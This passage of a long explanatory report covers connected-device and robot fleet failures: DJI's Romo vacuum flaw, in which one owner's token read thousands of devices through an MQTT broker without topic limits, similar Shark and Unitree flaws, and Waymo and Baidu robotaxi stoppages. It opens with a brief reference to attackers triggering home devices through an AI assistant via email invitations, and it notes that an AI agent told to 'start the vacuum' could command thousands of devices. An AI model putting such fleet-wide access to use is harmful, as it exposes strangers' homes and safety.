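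The threat is harder to dismiss because the attacker doesn't have to be near the home. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort. To start boilers in a thousand connected homes, an attacker would mainly need a thousand email addresses.

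## One credential that opened thousands of robot vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal got access to robot vacuums in thousands of homes without needing anyone's email address. Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona and leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, had bought a Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone company DJI that has a camera and a microphone. He thought it would be fun to steer it with a PlayStation 5 controller, so he used Claude Code to work out how DJI's phone app communicates with the company's servers and to write a program that did the same.

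The program had to present a token, so Azdoufal extracted the one for his own vacuum. When the program connected, thousands of other vacuums replied as well. The fullest account is a report by Sean Hollister for The Verge, which Digitpatrox reposted as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In a live demonstration Hollister watched on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries within nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages from them. Most reports round this up to 7,000. DJI's portable power stations, which people buy for home backup, use the same servers and brought the total to more than 10,000 devices.

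### A server that didn't check which vacuum

The Romo communicates through MQTT, a common messaging protocol for connected devices. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that all messages pass through a central server called a broker, which sorts them into channels called topics. For example, a vacuum numbered 1001 might send its battery level to the topic "1001/status" and receive commands on "1001/command". The owner's phone would receive the battery level from the first topic and send commands to the second.

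MQTT also lets a program subscribe to every topic at once by using a wildcard. A well-configured broker would refuse this request from an ordinary owner, or pass on only the messages from that owner's vacuum. DJI's broker handled authentication correctly but lacked most of the authorisation. According to DroneXL (2026), it had no limits on topics, so any program that had logged in could read the messages from every device.

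MQTT wildcards work only for listening, so a program must send commands to each topic separately. This is little protection, because the intercepted messages included each vacuum's serial number, and a program can work through a list of 6,700 numbers very quickly.

DJI pointed out that the vacuums had always encrypted their messages to the server, but encryption protects messages from someone who intercepts them on the way. The broker decrypted them and sent them to Azdoufal because it treated him as a legitimate recipient. For the same reason, storing the data on servers in the United States, as DJI does, doesn't determine who can read it. Azdoufal read it from Spain, and the security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that storing it in the United States wouldn't keep DJI's employees in China from accessing it either.

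### Whether strangers' vacuums could be driven

Many news reports describe Azdoufal as having had full control of thousands of robots. The accounts of the people involved are more limited:

| Ability | Azdoufal's account | What Hollister saw on 10 February | DJI's statement to The Verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Worked on other people's vacuums, tested with a friend | No longer possible | Not mentioned |
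| Camera and microphone | Worked on other people's vacuums, tested with a friend | Live video from Azdoufal's own vacuum only | A "theoretical potential" for access to video |
| Floor plans | Available for any vacuum | An accurate plan of a colleague's home | Not mentioned |
| Battery, current room, obstacles | Available for any vacuum | Live data from thousands of vacuums | Not mentioned |

Other people's vacuums could probably be driven as well as watched, but the main evidence is Azdoufal's account of a test with a friend. Hollister couldn't check it because DJI had blocked steering, video and sound before the demonstration, after both men contacted the company. The block is some evidence that those functions had been accessible. No source shows Azdoufal driving a stranger's vacuum, although DroneXL writes as if footage of this existed. Sims writes in *A developer accidentally gained control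 of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that Azdoufal could bypass the camera's PIN on any device, but Hollister saw him do this only on his own.

Hollister watched Azdoufal look up a Romo using only its 14-digit serial number, supplied by a colleague at The Verge who was reviewing the vacuum. Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had a floor plan with the correct shape and size of each room. The servers also revealed the vacuums' internet addresses, which give a rough location.

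A robot vacuum poses little physical danger, but in 2024 hackers took over vacuums made by Ecovacs, another Chinese company, and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse. The power stations might matter more, since somebody may depend on one during a blackout. Nobody has reported trying to switch one off through DJI's servers.

### Two versions of the repair

DJI says it found the flaw in an internal review in late January and immediately started work on a fix. It installed a first patch on 8 February but missed some of its servers. On 10 February, a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Hollister watched thousands of vacuums report to Azdoufal's laptop. DJI completed a second update that day, and by the next morning the program could no longer reach any vacuums, including Azdoufal's own.

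Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself. DJI maintains in *Security and Continuous Improvement*, published in March, that it did, and that two outside researchers reported the same problem afterwards. No public evidence settles who is right. The more serious point against DJI is that it announced a complete fix without checking all its servers.

The company's claims about misuse also changed a little. In February, it told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In March, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The two statements are compatible, but the first leaves open the possibility that someone looked into a few homes without permission.

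Azdoufal had also found at least two other weaknesses. One let owners see their own vacuum's video without entering the PIN, and The Verge considered the other too dangerous to describe. On 17 February, DroneXL reported that DJI had promised to address the remaining problems within weeks. In its March statement, DJI said it had fully fixed the server flaw but didn't mention the other two.

DJI treated its critic better this time than in 2017, when, according to DroneXL, it promised Finisterre $30,000 for reporting a leak of customer data and then threatened him with legal action. The finder of the vacuum flaw received a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. In September 2026, DJI launched a second Romo with what TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* calls "robust new privacy measures".

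### How far one token should reach

Imagine a company that has sold 10,000 devices to 5,000 households, each of which owns one vacuum and one power station. Every device has its own token. The number of devices that a thief can reach depends on what each token covers:

| One token covers | Devices exposed by one leaked token | Devices exposed by three, from different homes |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 | 3 |
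| One household | 2 | 6 |
| The whole fleet | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose also that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. On average, one of the 10,000 tokens will leak per year, which exposes one device if each token covers a single device. If each token covers the whole fleet, the chance that at least one leaks that year and exposes every device is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%.

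The difference grows as more devices are sold. With 50,000 devices, an owner whose token covers one device still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure through a leak. If each token covers the whole fleet, the chance that all 50,000 devices are exposed rises to more than 99%, because there are now five times as many tokens and a leak of any one exposes the whole fleet.

Even this calculation understates how weak DJI's security was, because nobody had to steal or leak a token. Azdoufal used the one that came with his vacuum, and anyone else who bought a Romo could have reached the whole fleet the same way.

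The restrictions that would have protected Gemini's users would also have made the assistant less useful. Limiting each token to its owner's devices barely reduces usefulness, since no customer needs access to a stranger's vacuum. A household token is a reasonable compromise for people who want one login for everything they own. The manufacturer needs a credential that reaches the whole fleet, for example to send updates, but it can keep that credential on its own systems instead of giving every customer an equivalent.

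Even if a token works only on its owner's vacuum, anyone who gets the token can still access that vacuum. A physical control could help, like the remote-start setting on Home Connect ovens. For instance, a vacuum might have a cover over the camera, or a button that allows remote driving for an hour. The Romo's PIN was meant to be a second check on the camera, but Azdoufal's program got the video without it.

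### What the coding assistant changed

Hollister wondered whether the AI had made the robots up, so he asked for a colleague's serial number. Azdoufal says he isn't a security professional. Working out an undocumented protocol from a phone app used to take specialist knowledge and a lot of patient work, and Claude Code evidently supplied much of both. But Azdoufal works with AI for a living, and Fortune (2026) describes him as a software engineer, so the case doesn't show that a complete beginner could have done it.

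As in Project Fetch, a model did most of the work of learning how a machine communicates. Manufacturers may have unintentionally come to rely on the difficulty of that work to keep people away from the controls. A server with no limits on topics is relatively safe while only a few specialists connect their own programs to it, but much less safe once any curious owner can.

The assistant didn't create the flaw, however, and it didn't break through any protection on the server. If the broker had checked which vacuum the token belonged to, the program would have found only one vacuum. A patient programmer could have found the flaw without AI.

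Custom programs that are easy to write also make accidents more likely. Azdoufal wasn't looking for other people's vacuums. If his program had been written to start every vacuum that replied to his login, a natural shortcut for someone who owns only one, it could have started thousands of them around the world. An AI agent told to "start the vacuum" could make the same mistake, and the server would have treated its commands as authorised.

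Manufacturers can use the same assistants to look for such flaws first. A missing permission check is a logic bug, a mistake that makes software do the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools often miss these. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical logic bugs when Anthropic simply pointed them at the code. The models missed almost half, so manufacturers still need careful design. But DJI should have a head start if it searches for these bugs, because it can read its own server code and Azdoufal couldn't.

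Outside certification may not be enough to ensure security. DJI's March statement lists three security standards that the Romo already met, including one tied to European requirements for connected devices. It doesn't say when the Romo was certified or whether the assessors examined the servers. If they tested only the vacuum, they could have found nothing wrong.

### The same mistake at Shark

In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the DJI case by remarking that everyone already knew connected devices were insecure. In July 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 published details of a similar flaw in vacuums made by the American company SharkNinja. Each Shark vacuum connects to Amazon's cloud service with a digital certificate, which works much like a token. Someone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in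 the same Amazon region.

The evidence of control is firmer here than in the DJI case. The researcher bought the test vacuums himself and used this access to take over a second one and watch live video from its camera. On some models, an intruder could also get the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices gave a response associated with the command feature. That is roughly a hundred times the number of vacuums in the DJI case. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) stresses that the researcher observed these devices but didn't break into them, and it found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

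Dividing the fleet by region limited the damage, since a certificate from one region was useless in another. But a region with more than a million devices is still far too large for a permission that should cover one device. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called it a classic failure to separate authentication from authorisation.

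The researcher told SharkNinja on 1 March, and the company promised to finish its work by 10 July but missed the date. He published his findings in mid-July, and SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July. This timing gives some support to Azdoufal's argument that following the usual reporting rules, instead of posting his discoveries online as he made them, would have left DJI's customers exposed for longer. But publishing before the fix also meant that for several days anyone could read how to attack vulnerable Shark vacuums.

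Both companies made the repair on their servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. A manufacturer can protect every machine at once through the same central server that gives an intruder access to them all.

### A humanoid within Bluetooth range

The Unitree G1, the humanoid robot that AI models struggled to control in simulation, had a related flaw. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that someone within Bluetooth range could take over the EDU version of the robot without a password and control the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers. One of the weaknesses that made this possible was in Unitree's cloud service, which would give any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking that they owned it.

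The attack works only within Bluetooth range, so it exposes far fewer robots than DJI's flaw did, at least at first. But a compromised G1 could attack another within range, so the attack might spread through a warehouse or a laboratory. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, and nobody knows how far it would spread elsewhere. In September 2025, other researchers had reported a Bluetooth takeover that could spread in the same way, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. It affected several Unitree models, including the Go2 robot dog that Anthropic used.

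The possible harm to people is also much greater. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports Laflamme's warning that an intruder could switch off its collision detection. A fleet-wide token for vacuums mainly threatens the privacy of many households, but an intruder who controls a single humanoid could injure a child.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, but took longer to address the faults in the robot itself. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that a corrected version of the robot's software existed. Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme hasn't tested it. A G1 without this update may still be vulnerable.

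Fixes for robots seem to lag behind fixes for other software. On 2 December, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a public database of security flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Spain's cybersecurity agency has also warned that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, can steer it without logging in. The agency knows of no fix.

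## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Machines that share software, staff or a control service can also fail together without an attacker. Robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers order through an app, did so twice. On 20 December 2025, cars in San Francisco from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, waited at unlit traffic lights for staff who couldn't answer them fast enough. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

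### A blackout in San Francisco

A fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

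The fullest timeline comes from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. The company says they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

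By then the cars had crossed many dark signals, and the company reports a total of more than 7,000 for the day. It also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car needed outside help, or appeared to. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to remove the car manually in the others, about 60. The county transport authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars, since each car in the area made nearly two stops on average.

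Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 long stops per 100 signals crossed, so the cars handled most junctions well. But a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one in that figure, and the longer stops caused most of the disruption. Waymo at first withheld its figures from the commission as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

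### Ambulances, fire engines and a busy hotline

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that agency staff identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks this is an undercount, because people dealing with an emergency had more urgent things to do than write reports. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

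Fire department records contain three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't say what happened to the patient.
- At 5:32 pm, the department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another one. A dispatcher who called the company was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

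The substation incident happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain it. The incident also fits poorly with Waymo's account of a smooth early afternoon.

The blackout left cars waiting for Waymo's permission to move, and dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening to try to have them moved. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Calls to 911 were about 40% above the daily average, although the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

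The magazine Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, the magazine found that six Waymos had blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven had closed a road at Alamo Square. It also found that the blackout was not an isolated case. San Francisco's bus drivers had recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and officers in Austin had learned to knock on an empty car's window to make it call for support.

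### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's staff provide remote assistance, responding to requests from the cars without driving them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how this works. When a car encounters something it can't resolve, it sends a request, a staff member replies, and the driving software determines whether to follow the advice. Nobody watches a particular car continuously.

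As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. The 70 include a team that deals with crashes and emergency services. This figure doesn't show how many people were working on the night of the blackout. The fleet has since grown to more than 4,000.

One person can look after 43 cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. This is the case when cars run into separate problems, such as a badly parked lorry or a confusing set of cones, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

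The confirmation is a kind of permission check, like the approval an AI assistant requests before it opens a window. The danger with home assistants is that people approve requests out of habit, but in San Francisco nobody was free to answer the cars' requests. Network delay hardly mattered, because the cars that caused trouble waited for minutes, while Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

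### How the backlog grows

As an invented example of how quickly such a queue can form, suppose 800 cars are driving in the area that loses power and 20 staff are available to help them. Each request takes one person one minute, so the staff can answer 20 a minute. They answer requests in order of arrival. On a normal evening the cars send 10 requests a minute and none has to wait. During the blackout they send 30 a minute for half an hour, then go back to 10.

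| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 45 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows by 10 requests a minute because 30 arrive and staff answer 20. When the surge ends, the backlog shrinks at the same rate, so a half-hour surge causes an hour of delays. About 1,040 requests wait two minutes or longer. Even at the peak, each car sends a request only about once every 27 minutes on average.

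Ten more staff would stop the queue from growing during the surge but wouldn't shorten it until the surge ended. Halving requests to 15 a minute would prevent the queue. A company preparing for a blackout therefore gains a lot by reducing how often its cars send requests.

In a real queue, a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, which slows the growth, but it may block other cars that then need help themselves. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. When that happens, answering requests in order of arrival works poorly, because a reply to the car at the front of a jam might free five behind it. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make the delays worse than the staff shortage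 alone would.

### More than 100 cars halt in Wuhan

Late on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan received reports that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said nobody was hurt and passengers were able to leave the cars. Some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic around them, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call. He then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

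The only official explanation is still the "system failure" that the police cited the next day. In late July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, noted that neither Baidu nor the government had published any details.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary by 凤凰网科技, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions, but it gives no source for either claim. The explanation is plausible, because a lost connection could stop many cars in different parts of a city within minutes, but investigators have not confirmed it. If it is correct, the Wuhan cars stopped because they had lost contact with a computer service, while the San Francisco cars were mostly still in contact with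 a service that had too few people.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Even without an official finding, one can be almost certain that the Wuhan cars had a cause in common. Imagine a fleet of 500 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. On average, one car will stall every two hours. If the stalls are independent of each other, the chance that exactly 100 cars stall in the same hour is

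C(500, 100) × 0.001^100 × 0.999^400 ≈ 10^−193

where C(500, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 cars out of 500. Including the cases with more than 100 barely changes the result. This would never happen in the lifetime of the universe, so when 100 cars do stop together, the assumption of independence must be wrong.

Engineers call a single fault that disables many machines at once a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which splits a machine's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from a shared cause that stops every machine together, with probability βQ. The remaining failures, with probability (1 − β)Q, affect one machine at a time. For the imaginary fleet, where Q is 1 in 1,000 per hour:

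| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all 500 cars stop in a given hour | Average time between such events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | About 11 years |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | About 14 months |

The average car stalls equally often in both rows, so a regulator who looked only at stalls per car or per mile couldn't tell the two fleets apart, even though one paralyses a city ten times as often.

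Making each car more reliable doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose β is 1% and engineers remove nine-tenths of the individual faults but not the shared one. Stalls become much rarer, but the whole fleet still stops every 11 years, and β rises to about 9%. Adding cars to the fleet doesn't make a shared fault less likely, and it increases the number of cars the fault stops. The same was true of the fleet-wide token for DJI's vacuums.

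The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault stops every car or none, whereas in San Francisco most cars crossed most dark junctions. The stoppages happened because the cars followed the same cautious rule, met the same blackout and depended on the same staff, though each of these was harmless by itself. No part of the cars had broken down, and a second computer in every car would have made no difference, because it would have sent the same question to the same staff.

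### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping is a sensible default for a single car that can't interpret what it sees, because a stationary car won't run anyone over. "Minimal risk condition" is the industry's term for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Several companies told the office of US Senator Edward Markey that their cars reach this state by pulling over to the side of the road if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous, because other drivers may hit the car, its passengers have no safe way to leave, and an ambulance may get stuck behind it.

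Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. At level 4, a car needs no human to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where the automation still depends on a person. If regulators agreed, companies could no longer describe such a car as fully able to handle problems by itself.

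The difficulty goes back to the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses any action that no rule allows. This works for a computer file, because a refusal leaves the file as it was. But a car waiting at a junction for permission to cross is already in other people's way. A ten-second wait does almost no harm, but a five-minute wait may hold up a fire engine. A better default would change with time, so that a car whose request had gone unanswered for a minute would look for a place to pull over.

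A car won't always find a free kerb. During the blackout the streets were full, and some cars had none within reach. Driving on without confirmation is also risky, because a car that misjudges a dark junction could hit a cyclist. But William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. That seems right for this blackout, given how many dark signals the cars had crossed, but it is less convincing for a kind of emergency the software has not handled before.

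Waiting also uses energy. Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car with an empty battery can't act on advice, so cars that had only paused now needed tow trucks.

### Waymo's cars now ask less often

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to every car there. Product director Chinmay Jain told the city hearing that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic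 lights, so that staff can react before a backlog forms.

Waymo made the fleet safer by letting cars in a marked region cross junctions that previously required a human's approval. The safety lost by removing this check depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo's filing doesn't include that figure. If staff nearly always approved the crossing, the check added little except delay.

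With the repair, one message changes the behaviour of every car in a region, so an error in the message, or a failure to send it, would affect all of them. The repair also deals only with dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars might need guidance about cracked roads, closed bridges and people walking in the street, all in the same minute and over a damaged phone network.

The hotline needed a separate fix, because better driving software doesn't shorten a dispatcher's wait on hold. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company "did not perform well" in this respect, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Cooper said a line would now always be open for large events. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, compared the 50-minute wait with a new state law that requires an answer within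 30 seconds, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Mahmood also complained that the city has no power to regulate robotaxis, which the state regulates instead.

### China freezes permits, then resumes

Chinese authorities reacted much more forcefully to the Wuhan outage. In April, they stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles nationwide, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed officials and insiders. Companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to another city. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, while rivals such as Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

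The freeze lasted about three months. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and by 23 July some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. People in Wuhan had been filming Apollo Go cars back on the streets since early July, some with a safety driver inside. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that passengers could order rides in three districts.

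The freeze on expansion also punished companies whose cars had not stopped, but it suited the risk, because a shared fault does more damage in a larger fleet. The freeze ended without a public explanation of the fault, so other companies and foreign regulators can't check their own systems for it.

A new national standard, which would be mandatory, may matter more in the long run. Its drafters completed a version on 16 June. It would require the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing the problem to remote staff. This covers both the lost connection that may have stopped the cars in Wuhan and the requests for remote help that went unanswered in San Francisco. The standard's effect will depend largely on whether stopping in a traffic lane counts as reasonable.

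### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often staff help the cars, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can repeat the queue calculation with real figures or judge whether 70 people are enough.

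According to the report, Waymo was the only company to use remote staff abroad. They work in the Philippines, make up half of its remote workforce, and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Besides answering questions, Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Average one-way network delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal rule sets a limit.

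Some of these concerns seem overstated. An extra tenth of a second matters when a person is steering, but much less when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no. The report's evidence about bad advice is more worrying. The companies all said that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. A human check can fail because nobody answers or because the answer is wrong, and adding staff solves only the first problem. It might worsen the second if companies hired quickly and trained people less.

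### Whether companies must prove they are ready

In its defence, Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the city. It also points out that dark traffic lights had caused gridlock across the city during the blackout, and that officials had asked residents to stay at home. These are fair points, and a city that banned robotaxis because of one bad evening could end up with more injuries. But the crash figure is an average over ordinary driving, so it is little evidence of how the fleet behaves when hundreds of cars have the same problem.

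Critics mostly want evidence of how robotaxi companies would handle emergencies. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a company that handled a blackout badly should have to prove it could handle an earthquake. In a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they failed to demand this. Koopman has also suggested mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials present. Missy Cummings, who directs the robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

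Cummings also does not consider the blackout a freak event. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city's records partly support her. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency, spent 38 minutes on the line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

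Unions representing drivers have used the blackout to argue that robotaxis are not ready. The director of Teamsters California called the technology "premature and dangerous" (Fortune, 2025). The union's members stand to lose work to driverless vehicles, so the union, like Waymo, has a clear interest in the outcome.

San Francisco's more modest request is that the state require each company to write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it, test it in joint exercises and update it as the fleet grows. The requirements would increase with the number of cars. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules, because the company had already identified improvements.

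The city has the better argument. Waymo's repairs may well prevent another backlog at dark traffic lights, but the company chose and tested them itself, and it still treats data on stoppages as confidential. An exercise in which 500 simulated cars lose their connection during an earthquake would cost little compared with running a fleet of thousands. It would also show a company's staff and the fire department how long the queue gets, with no real ambulance waiting in it.

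## California removes Waymo from its freeways

San Francisco could only ask for stricter rules on robotaxis, but the state issues the permits that define where the cars may drive. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo had tried a milder limit itself, but three days later three more of its cars entered closed lanes.

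### Roads, weather, speed and time

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which its maker intends it to drive. For example, a car's domain might be streets with a limit of up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, but not in snow. The legal definition in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) document *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also covers the presence or absence of particular traffic and road features.

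A domain resembles the scope of a token. A server can look up whether a token covers the oven, but a limit on driving in snow has no effect unless the car or its operator notices that it is snowing.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer identifies the domain and certifies that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The DMV then decides whether to approve the application. A manufacturer applying for its first deployment permit must normally have tested its cars for at least 50,000 miles throughout the domain. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To amend the permit's operating limits, it normally needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

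Waymo's permitted driving area grew under this system. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) describes an approval covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo still needed a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve its planned service in San Diego.

Narrowing a domain is much easier. A company can do it at any time, and rules from April 2026 let the DMV limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives or the weather it drives in when public safety requires it, according to The Robot Report. One ground for action, an "imminent hazard", lets the DMV act before anyone is hurt. The DMV defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete.

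Waymo applies each limit through its own software. The state cannot shut off the cars itself, and the DMV's power comes from its control of the permit.

### From closed ramps in Phoenix to a state ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It reported the first failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride in May his car sped up as it passed construction signs and that police chased it.

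Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed its software and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a formal record of the defect and its remedy, and the cars could stay on the road. Public freeway rides returned in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), but the cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
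|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars are involved in eight closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars drive into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
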